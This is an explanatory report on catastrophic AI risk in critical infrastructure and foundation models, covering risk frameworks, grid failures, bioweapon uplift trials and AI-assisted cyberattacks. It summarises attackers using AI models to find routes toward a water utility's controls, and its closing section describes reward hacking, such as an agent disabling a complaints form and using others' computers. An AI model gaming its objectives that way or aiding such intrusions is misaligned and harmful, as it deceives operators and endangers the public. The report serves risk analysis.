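# Catastrophic AI risk in infrastructure and foundation models, and how risk frameworks can cover it

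## What a risk framework does, and what makes a risk catastrophic

Artificial intelligence (AI) could harm a whole society in two main ways. One is through critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as power, water, transport, health care, finance and communications, whose failure would endanger a society. For example, a power company might use an AI controller to balance its grid. On a cold evening, the controller could misread data from faulty sensors, disconnect one line after another, and leave several million people without electricity, even though nobody intended any harm.

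The other route is through general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone with a grudge and no laboratory training could ask such a model how to make a biological weapon and get the help they lacked. Both cases are hypothetical, but fear of biological weapons has already changed how companies release their models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

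A risk framework is a standard, law or company policy that sets out how an organisation should identify, assess, reduce and review risks. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would do very severe harm to society. The required severity depends on the framework, and legal definitions differ on the number of deaths or the amount of damage. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is often referred to in this field. It is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size in any sector, written by the US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

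### Which AI, and in whose hands

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many different tasks. The same model might draft contracts for a law firm and summarise maintenance logs for a waterworks. Terms for these models vary. Bengio and colleagues write "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, while *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses "GPAI/foundation models" as a single term for all the competing labels.

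A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. Laws often define the category by the amount of computing power used in training. A model loses frontier status when newer models overtake it, but it keeps its abilities. Years later, it can still give a weapon-maker any help it could give at release.

The grid controller in the example may be neither of these things. It could be a narrow program that only balances electricity, and a framework that covers only frontier models would miss it. The two routes can also combine. If many power companies build their controllers on one foundation model, a single flaw in that model could make all the controllers fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate parts fail at once because they share a defect or dependency. Barrett and colleagues list correlated failures of this kind among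 the ways a foundation model could have catastrophic effects.

Responsibility usually falls on both the developer that trains the model and the operator that uses it, such as a power company. NIST points out that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and that operators may not realise that their particular use carries risks the developer never considered. Judging the risk in the blackout case requires knowledge from both, because the developer may know how the model behaves when its input data are bad, and the power company knows what happens when a line goes dead.

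### Risk as probability times consequence

NIST defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be, without fixing how to combine the two. The simplest way is to multiply them. Baum, in *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, recommended this in a 2021 submission that also urged NIST to address catastrophic risk explicitly:

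R = P × C

P is the probability that the event happens within a stated period, and C is the consequence if it does, in money, deaths or some other unit. Multiplying them means an unlikely event can rank high if its consequences are large enough. In an invented example, the power company faces a 50% chance each year of a local outage that would cost $2 million, so R is $1 million a year. It also faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a regional blackout that would cost $10 billion, so R is $10 million a year. If the company ranked risks by probability alone, it would prepare for the local outage and neglect the blackout, even though the blackout risk is ten times as large.

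The period matters because the same hazard has very different probabilities over different spans. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a blackout each year comes to about 3% over a controller's 30-year life, if each year's chance is independent of the others, and roughly 1 in 12,000 over a single month. A reader who sees "3%" or "1 in 12,000" without a period cannot judge how serious the risk is.

Baum also gives a variant for events that recur, R = F × C, which replaces probability with frequency. F is the expected number of events per year or other unit of time. Suppose a software fault cuts off a neighbourhood 20 times a year, at $50,000 a time. The probability of at least one such cut in a year is practically 1, so P × C gives $50,000, the cost of a single cut, while F × C gives $1 million, the cost of all 20. For rare events the two versions give nearly the same result, since an event that happens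 on average once in a thousand years has a yearly probability of almost exactly 1 in 1,000.

The risk also depends on whose losses are included in C. If the regional blackout would cost the power company $200 million in repairs, lost sales and penalties, out of the $10 billion it would cost everyone, the company's own risk is $200,000 a year and society's is $10 million. A safeguard that prevents the blackout entirely for $1 million a year would then cost five times the company's expected losses, but only a tenth of society's. Both calculations are correct, but they lead to opposite decisions. The gap widens with the size of the disaster, because a company cannot lose more than everything it owns, while the harm to other people has no such limit.

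NIST's own publications count harm in both ways. The 2023 framework lists individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet as those that can be harmed. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin about draft guidance on technology risk inside organisations, has them express risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms". That is sensible for an executive who must compare a software risk with a currency risk, but it counts harm to outsiders only to the extent that it leads to a lawsuit, bad publicity or a failure of the organisation's mission. A power company whose mission is to supply electricity would count some of the harm from the blackout, while a software firm that sold it the controller might count very little. Baum's remedy was to include consequences for society directly in C.

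Even with C counted in full, a single product hides something. Compare a controller that causes $10 million of small losses every year with one that causes nothing for centuries and then, on average once in a thousand years, a $10 billion blackout. R is the same for both. Only the second carries much tail risk, meaning risk from outcomes that are unlikely but far worse than the usual ones. (The name comes from the thin end of a graph of possible losses.)

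Experience is a poor guide to tail risk. If the yearly chance of a blackout is 1 in 1,000, the company has a 99% chance of going ten years without one. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, the company still has a 90% chance. Ten years without a blackout therefore gives the company little evidence about which risk it faces, even though one is ten times the other.

Catastrophic risks overlap with tail risks, but they are defined by the severity of the harm to society and need not be unlikely. A trading error that bankrupts one mid-sized firm is far out in the tail of that firm's losses but does little harm to society. NIST's 2023 framework ranks most risks by priority, but where "catastrophic risks are present", it advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage the risks sufficiently. NIST sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic", so each organisation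 has to decide when that advice applies.

### The cycle of a risk framework

Most risk frameworks follow a sequence of steps that predates the current concern about AI. The International Organization for Standardization's general guideline, *Risk management* (2018), also known as ISO 31000, orders the steps as identification, analysis, evaluation, treatment, and monitoring and review. Before taking these steps, the organisation defines its scope and the risk criteria it will use to judge what it finds. If it chose the criteria after seeing the results, it could always choose ones that it passes.

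At the power company, engineers might identify a scenario, such as the controller acting on bad sensor data, and then analyse it by working out how likely it is in a year and how far the outage would spread. *ISO 31000:2018*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, describes the next step, evaluation, as applying the criteria to judge a risk's scale, significance and priority. Analysis might find a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an outage affecting four million people, and evaluation is the judgement that this risk is too high.

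The next step is treatment, for which NIST names four options: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk. The company could mitigate the risk by fitting a device that stops the controller from disconnecting more than a few lines without a human's approval. It could avoid the risk by not installing the controller. It could also transfer the risk by buying insurance, which would protect the company's finances but wouldn't reduce the number of people who lose power. Transfer alone therefore does almost nothing to protect society from a catastrophic risk. The risk that remains after treatment is called residual risk. The company monitors it, watches for near misses, and repeats the cycle when the software or the grid changes.

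NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the framework, divides the same work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Map covers the setting of an AI system and the risks that arise there, Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers decisions about what to do. The functions do not line up one to one with the ISO steps:

| Step in the cycle | NIST function | What NIST asks for |
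|---|---|---|
| Set criteria | Map | A documented risk tolerance |
| Identify | Map | The system's purposes, users, setting and possible effects on people and society |
| Analyse | Map, Measure | The likelihood and size of each effect; suitable metrics, starting with the most significant risks |
| Evaluate | Measure, Manage | A check of residual risk against the tolerance; a decision on whether to proceed |
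| Treat | Manage | A planned response to each high-priority risk; a record of the risk that remains |
| Monitor | Measure, Manage | Tracking of known and emerging risks; plans for incidents and recovery |

Govern has no row because it applies to the other three functions. It covers who is responsible, what training they have, how often the organisation reviews its process, and whether senior executives take responsibility for the decisions. NIST says the four functions are not a checklist and don't have to be followed in a fixed order, although it expects most users to put Govern in place first and then start with Map.

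Under the Measure function, NIST asks organisations to document the risks they cannot measure and to consider ways of tracking them anyway. This matters for catastrophes because the worst dangers are often the hardest to measure, and a danger with no metric could otherwise be left out. Barrett and colleagues, who adapted the framework for developers of foundation models, include the NIST request among their minimum expectations.

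NIST also does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which it describes as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Two power companies could therefore follow every step and reach opposite decisions about the same controller. The gap between organisation and society also appears here, because a company may count every household in the blackout area when it works out C and then decide for itself how much of that risk those households should bear.

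On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework for public comment. It keeps the same four functions but has a new name, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now use in place of "AI". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines "SI agents" as systems that take in information and act autonomously towards a specified goal. That definition includes many ordinary AI agents, not only machines cleverer than any human.

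### Standards, laws and company policies

Frameworks also differ in how binding they are. NIST's is a voluntary standard that an organisation may adopt in full or in part. NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself create the accountability and incentives that good risk management needs.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is legally binding on developers within its scope. Bengio and colleagues cite it and the European Union's AI Act as laws that require companies to share information about the risks of general-purpose AI in some cases.

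OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a company policy that, in the version Bengio and colleagues summarised in February 2026, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. When a model reaches the level OpenAI labels "High", the policy requires safeguards and security controls. At "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Because the company knows its own models, these rules can be more specific than those in a general standard, but the company can also rewrite them.

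The categories overlap. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, but that a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements.

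Coverage is also uneven. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for frontier models in 2025, and most such frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities, and models that act autonomously. They address the risk of someone getting help with a weapon much more directly than the risk of a power company's controller malfunctioning. The company would have to manage that risk under its own framework.

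## How AI used in critical infrastructure could cause a catastrophe

Several things would have to go wrong for the power company's grid controller to cause a catastrophe. The company would have to let the software operate equipment directly instead of only advising staff. The software would have to encounter conditions that its training data did not cover, and act on them faster than anyone could intervene. Staff would have to be unable to take over by hand, because they had lost the skill or the company had scrapped the manual controls. The resulting blackout would then have to disrupt services that run on electricity, such as water and telephones. Parts of this chain have already happened without AI, most clearly in the North American blackout of 2003, but the evidence that AI would start it is weaker.

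### From advice to control

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. A program that tracks a transformer's temperature and suggests a repair is advisory, because an engineer decides what to do. A program that opens a circuit breaker itself is in the control loop, the repeating cycle of measuring, deciding and adjusting that keeps a physical process steady. A bad command from such a program takes effect at once, so it can do harm without a person acting on it.

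Many reported uses of AI in critical infrastructure are advisory. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists monitoring, predictive maintenance and decision support. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* adds software that detects abnormal behaviour on power grids and predicts disruptions to transport. According to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026), an AI system called SMART gives recommendations to American air traffic controllers but is not connected to the main systems they use to handle traffic.

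In other uses, AI comes closer to controlling the infrastructure itself. OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy and AI, lists real-time load management among American uses, and HSToday reports that utilities use AI to balance load. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) describes power grids, factories and data centres moving AI "from supporting roles into the control loop". In battery, solar and wind farms, some operators are exploring AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

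Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for operational technology, and so has a commercial interest in the warning. Lee also gives no adoption figures, and "exploring" could mean a trial at one battery site or routine use at hundreds. Private companies, which make up 80% of the owners and operators of US critical infrastructure according to OpenMined, can change their control software without telling the public. It is therefore unclear how far operators in the United States or Europe have moved from using AI for advice to using it for control.

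*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a year-long study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concluded that AI is being adopted in critical infrastructure faster than its risks can be guarded against. The study compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The study calls for action now, arguing that fixes will become far more expensive once AI is embedded in the same systems.

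They also argue that the stakes depend on the sector. A model failure at a bank might give a customer a needless fraud alert, while the failure of an AI control system at a utility might cut off power and water. This comparison somewhat understates the risk at banks, since a fault in a payment system could leave millions of people unable to buy food. But control systems are different, as the comparison shows, because their errors have physical effects.

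### Unfamiliar conditions, speed and lost skills

A machine-learning model that controls a power grid learns from past records, which mostly cover ordinary days, so it may respond badly to rare conditions. Suppose ice disables a third of the power company's sensors, so that they report no current although the real current has not changed. The controller calculates that neighbouring lines must be carrying the missing power and disconnects them to stop them overheating, which would be reasonable if the readings were correct. Their power then shifts to the remaining lines and overloads them.

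Engineers could have written a rule for iced sensors if they had thought of it, but nobody can list in advance every condition missing from the training data. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems designed for uncertainty that can be modeled statistically, such as how demand varies from one winter evening to the next, struggle with cascading failures and crises. In a cascade, each power line that fails changes how power flows through all the others, so patterns from past data stop holding just when the controller depends on them. This argument is based on how such systems work and does not establish how often they would fail in practice.

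Speed makes the error harder to catch. If the controller issues a command every two seconds and an engineer needs five minutes to understand what is happening, the controller will have issued 150 commands before the engineer can act. Requiring human approval may not help much, because an engineer who has approved thousands of correct suggestions has little reason to study the next one. If engineers approve every suggestion, an advisory system works almost as if it controlled the equipment directly.

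The engineer also needs another way to run the grid. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer chances to intervene in real time or to reverse course. If nobody has switched lines by hand for ten years, the training and the old control panels look like a waste of money to the company.

Lee points out that AI could disrupt infrastructure even if it never malfunctions. If a fall in the AI market bankrupted a supplier, its software could disappear overnight, and an operator without a manual fallback would be unable to keep running. Lee also worries that operators often collect too little data from their equipment to tell a cyberattack from a malfunction or a human error. After a blackout, such an operator might restart the system that caused it.

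### The blackout of 2003

About 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power on 14 August 2003, after problems that began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. AI played no part, but the case is relevant because investigators worked out, almost minute by minute, how a software failure in a control room contributed to outages cascading across the region.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
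| 12:37 | The regional coordinator's main tool for assessing the grid stops working properly, and stays out for most of the next three hours |
| 13:31 | A generating unit at FirstEnergy's Eastlake plant shuts down unexpectedly |
| About 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm and logging software fails |
| 15:05:41 | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and disconnects, the first of several to fail |
| About 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line disconnects, and the cascade begins |

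*Tracking the Blackout bug* (The Register, 2004) reported that the alarm fault was in about four million lines of code. Two parts of the program could write to the same data at the same moment, and the resulting corruption sent the alarm process into an endless loop. The software stopped raising alarms without obviously crashing, and FirstEnergy's employees were unaware of the failure, according to the trade publication EEPower.

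The regional coordinator might have warned them, but its own tool for calculating what would happen if another line or generator failed was not working. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* attributes this to human error and the loss of a line elsewhere.

FirstEnergy's staff had time to act. According to the online outlet BTW Media, which draws on the official investigation, the grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05, some 50 minutes after the alarms failed. Lines kept failing and voltage kept falling for another hour before the cascade became uncontrollable. If the staff had understood the situation, they could have deliberately cut power to part of the Cleveland area to save the rest. Then the Sammis-Star line failed. According to EEPower, this closed the high-voltage path from eastern to northern Ohio and instantly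 overloaded lines in neighbouring areas.

Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion, and some places had no power for up to four days.

FirstEnergy's alarm software only advised operators and could not open breakers, yet its failure contributed to the 2003 blackout. Keeping AI out of the control loop is therefore not enough to make it harmless. An AI assistant that summarised alarms for control-room staff could fail similarly, and it might keep producing plausible, reassuring summaries, whereas FirstEnergy's software just stopped issuing alarms.

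*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the grid reliability body NERC, traced the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. FirstEnergy had trained its staff poorly and had let trees grow too close to its lines. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable and called for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties. Congress authorised such rules in 2005.

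A utility that trims its trees, trains its staff and checks that its alarms work could survive a bad software failure, which is partly reassuring about AI. But AI might weaken those defences if companies use it as a reason to employ fewer trained people.

### How a failure spreads to other services

Most essential services can run for a while without mains electricity. Hospitals have generators, phone masts have batteries and some towns have water towers. A short blackout therefore does limited harm, but a long one exhausts these reserves one after another.

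Skinner's *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (2026) describes a 2018 study of an extreme power outage "beyond modern experience" by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a US federal body. The council found that a hospital could have first priority for electricity and still be unable to function because the water and sewage systems that serve it were off. It also found that experts knew too little about how sectors depend on each other or how long each could operate without power, which makes the total harm from a long blackout very hard to predict.

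The data centres that run AI need electricity, water for cooling, and telecommunications to carry their data. Pendleton and colleagues point out that the dependencies now run both ways, because AI is becoming essential to managing the grid and protecting communications networks.

Suppose a power company's AI controller runs in a distant data centre with enough diesel for two days, and the phone masts linking the company to it have batteries for four hours. Four hours into a blackout, the controller is still running but the company can no longer reach it. The phone company cannot restore its masts until the power returns, and the power company cannot restart the grid in the usual way until it reaches the controller. Staff who know how to restart the grid by hand could still do so, but if the company has let them go, the blackout lasts much longer than the original fault required.

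The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited this mutual dependence in arguing that the US government should designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure (SC Media, *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*, 2026). The group was mainly concerned about attacks, but an accident at a large AI supplier could spread through the same dependencies.

An outage at Microsoft on 12 November 2026 gives some idea of what it means to depend on one supplier. An ordinary software defect caused it, not AI. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect went unnoticed in the Windows servers that connected users to their email until three routine conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. The servers could normally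 have handled all three together, but with the defect they stopped responding. The system then automatically redistributed the traffic, much as a power grid shifts load from a failed line onto the others.

The Microsoft 365 outage reached 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). *Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned* (Wilkins, 2026) describes one effect of the outage. At a German theme park, a faulty dosing system pumped too much chlorine into a swimming pool. A separate safety system detected the problem and emailed a warning, which never arrived. Fifteen guests were injured, and four went to hospital. Microsoft had no role in the dosing, and the pool's owners may never have considered that their safety system depended on an email provider.

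### What AI has caused so far

A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 involved, on a small scale, several of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee, and that the blackout produced more requests than staff could answer promptly. The power failure had disrupted transport and overwhelmed a human backup that worked on normal days. The harm was congestion and a suspended taxi service.

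A much larger disruption came on 13 November 2026, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted take-offs across the United States for more than four hours. Slashdot's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop for All Aircraft* (2026) reported nearly 5,000 cancellations and roughly 10,000 delays by that evening. Early findings pointed to a contractor that was updating old equipment at a remote site, according to NPR's *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026). Some people had suspected SMART, the FAA's new AI system, but Ryan reports that officials ruled it out because it only makes recommendations and has no link to the systems that controllers rely on.

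AI may have contributed indirectly to other outages that month. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws in software, so companies are rushing to install fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws. Some of those fixes caused systems to fail, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly gave this explanation for recent banking glitches and said that customers' money was safe (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

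Sources disagree on how many of the outages the patches caused. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI That Caused* (Tangermann, 2026) relied on a *Washington Sun* report that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had told Congress that patches were to blame. The headline's claim that AI caused the outages is overstated, because even on this account, people overloaded old systems by installing too many updates at once, and no AI system malfunctioned. Crosscheck's fact-check, *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), found that the *Sun*'s story rested on three anonymous sources and conflicted with official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA. Skinner reported on 22 November that no common cause had yet been confirmed. The patch explanation is credible for some bank outages, since Moynihan gave it on the record, but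 not for the whole series.

*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported that attackers are also using AI against water systems and power plants. This is misuse of a model rather than a failure of AI inside the infrastructure.

No AI controller shut down a utility in these cases, and the direct harm from AI was minor. This is weak evidence of safety, because even ten years without a disaster would reveal little about the risk of a rare one, and AI has been used in control loops for less time than that, at an unknown number of sites. The record does show that AI in infrastructure is not currently a frequent danger.

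### How far existing safeguards would stop it

Power engineers have long avoided relying on any single piece of software. Protective relays measure the current and voltage on a line and trigger a circuit breaker, often within a tenth of a second, when the readings indicate a fault. They act without instructions from the control room. If an AI controller sent far too much power down a line, a relay would normally disconnect the line before the equipment suffered serious damage.

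Relays protect equipment, however, and customers can lose power as a result. In 2003, a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, which had no short circuit, because very high current and low voltage produced the same reading as a distant fault. Relays then disconnected other overloaded lines for similar reasons, which helped spread the cascade. In the iced-sensor example, where the controller disconnects healthy lines, relays would not reverse the error and would disconnect the overloaded lines as well.

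Grid operators also keep enough spare capacity to survive the sudden loss of any one large line or generator, which protects well against a single bad command. After a loss, staff need time to rearrange the grid so that it can survive the next one, and American rules have typically allowed them about 30 minutes. A controller that opened five lines in ten seconds would use up this spare capacity long before they could do so.

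A fail-safe controller moves equipment to a safe state when something goes wrong. A chlorine pump that switched off above a set concentration would have protected the hotel's guests without any email. The FAA applied the same principle in the November ground stop. When radar data became inconsistent, it kept aircraft on the ground, which greatly disrupted passengers' travel, while more than 3,500 aircraft already in the air continued under established procedures.

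A fail-safe design can stop a pump or keep an aircraft parked because both are safe when stationary. Switching off a power grid, a hospital's electricity or a city's water pressure causes the harm that engineers want to prevent. A controller for these services has to fall back on something that keeps working, such as a simpler program or a trained person, so the fail-safe design is only as good as that fallback.

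Existing safeguards would probably stop most AI errors from growing into regional blackouts and limit the damage from many of the rest. Relays disconnect equipment before it burns out, so engineers can usually switch it back on. This is why most people who lost power in the 2003 blackout had it back within days. A much worse catastrophe would require an outage long enough to exhaust the reserves of hospitals, waterworks and phone networks.

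AI could make such an outage more likely if companies lost the ability to restart by hand, or if many of them relied on one model that failed everywhere at once. It could also make the relays less independent. Modern relays are small computers whose settings engineers can change remotely. If a company let its AI controller adjust those settings to send more power through its lines, one error could both overload a line and disable the relay meant to protect it.

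## How foundation models could cause a catastrophe

Unlike a grid controller, a foundation model can contribute to a catastrophe without operating any equipment. Someone could use it to make a weapon or hack into a water system. The model could take harmful actions that its developer never intended. A single defect in the model could also appear in every product that runs on it.

The type of evidence varies between these dangers. Researchers have run controlled trials on misuse, and security companies have recorded real attacks. For loss of control, there is one well-documented incident, from July 2026. Concern about common-cause failure rests mostly on arithmetic and on experience with ordinary software. Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025, so some of their findings need checking against later events.

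### Biological and chemical weapons

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, materials and laboratory skill. A chatbot supplies knowledge, but it is unclear how far that makes up for a lack of skill. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from AI compared with the tools they already had. Researchers measure it by giving AI to some people and only the internet to others, then comparing the results.

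*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether language models help novices do biology in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

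Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is very weak evidence, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

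Partial progress was more informative. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference or more than doubled the novices' chances. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

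AI helped far more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat biology experts on three of the four tests the experts had taken, though this may overstate the novices' advantage because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was small. Ten people from outside the sciences did the written tasks, and 47 with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks.

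The obvious explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn only by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. They focused on a task that required participants to choose pieces of DNA and then join them. In the original records, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them (21%) to have completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

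The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used the right pieces and a workable method. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Many of the other 27 had failed before their manual skill mattered, in some cases because the models had given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect a new trial to find more uplift. That is plausible, but only such a trial could confirm it, since people who received better advice might still have failed at the bench.

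Tests of 2026 models are inconclusive. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) measured how well models plan complete experiments of this type. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. Its failures were more often missing checks that an experienced biologist would routinely include than gaps in basic knowledge, which were rare. A novice would be unlikely to notice that the checks were missing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam, a new model, or an existing one. Beam's developers concluded that neither model helped materially, but acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant.

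In the largest 2026 study of attack planning, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group had only a search engine, another had an AI model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised its plans with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

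The model's instructions sometimes matched an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological plans. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, would usually kill far fewer people than a successful biological attack, because contamination does not pass from person to person as a disease does. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, which used the findings in deciding whether to release the model, so an independent replication would be useful.

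There is little evidence of actual attempts. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reported that Anthropic's systems had refused to help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Someone applying for scientific funding probably has training and a laboratory, so the case reveals little about novices. Such requests are also hard to judge because the same research could serve medicine or a weapons programme.

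Bengio and colleagues concluded that it was still hard to assess how much practical barriers, such as getting materials, hold back would-be attackers. The 2026 studies have reduced uncertainty about planning and advice much more than about what a determined person could physically make.

### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

To cause a catastrophe in infrastructure, a cyberattack generally has to reach operational technology at enough sites to overwhelm the usual backups. Many break-ins end in the office network, where the intruder finds emails and customer records. To go further, the intruder has to recognise which computer leads to the pumps or circuit breakers, get past its defences, and know which commands would do damage. Knowledge of those commands used to be rare among ordinary criminals.

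An attack in Mexico shows how AI can help with part of this. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several government organisations. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the attack on one victim, a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. The attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial equipment. While exploring the office network, Claude identified one server as a valuable target and a route towards the plant's controls. The attempt to get in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the controls.

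Dragos concluded that AI had sped up the attack and made the industrial equipment easier to find, but had contributed no new techniques for attacking such equipment. It also wrote that public discussion had sometimes exaggerated the danger of AI attacking infrastructure by itself, and that it had not seen attackers with that capability. This assessment is somewhat more credible because Dragos sells security and would gain from a more frightening one.

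AI has changed ordinary cybercrime and espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed an operation in September 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had Claude carry out attacks, and tried to get into about 30 organisations worldwide, according to Fortune (2025). A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that lone individuals and small criminal groups were working the same way. In one case, intruders broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

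Most of the harm in these cases was stolen data. In one case, however, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could remotely control the electric-car chargers in its customers' homes. Control of enough chargers could affect a power grid, which has to match supply and demand from second to second. Anthropic reported this only as the criminals' claim and did not say how many chargers were involved.

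Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Its analysts found that how well users could organise AI to do the work, rather than their technical skill, now separated high-risk users from low-risk ones. This is good evidence that such attacks happen, but it is a poor guide to how common they are, because the figures cover only people whom one company caught and Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 report as unusually novel.

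Defenders use the same abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and a utility could use such an agent to repair its systems before anyone attacked them. They left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Defenders may be worse off in infrastructure than elsewhere, because a utility often cannot shut down a pump controller whenever a fix arrives, and some industrial equipment stays in service for decades.

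The number of skilled people available has long limited how many targets a group could attack at once. AI is loosening that limit for break-ins to office networks. To cause a catastrophe, attackers would also have to compromise the systems that control physical equipment, at many utilities at once and for long enough to exhaust the utilities' reserves. The attacks that Dragos and Anthropic describe did not come near that.

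### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This could begin with the training that makes models useful. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, and it may learn to earn the reward in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. If a power company told an AI agent to reduce outage complaints, the agent might disable the complaints form. An agent with wider access could find shortcuts that use other people's computers.

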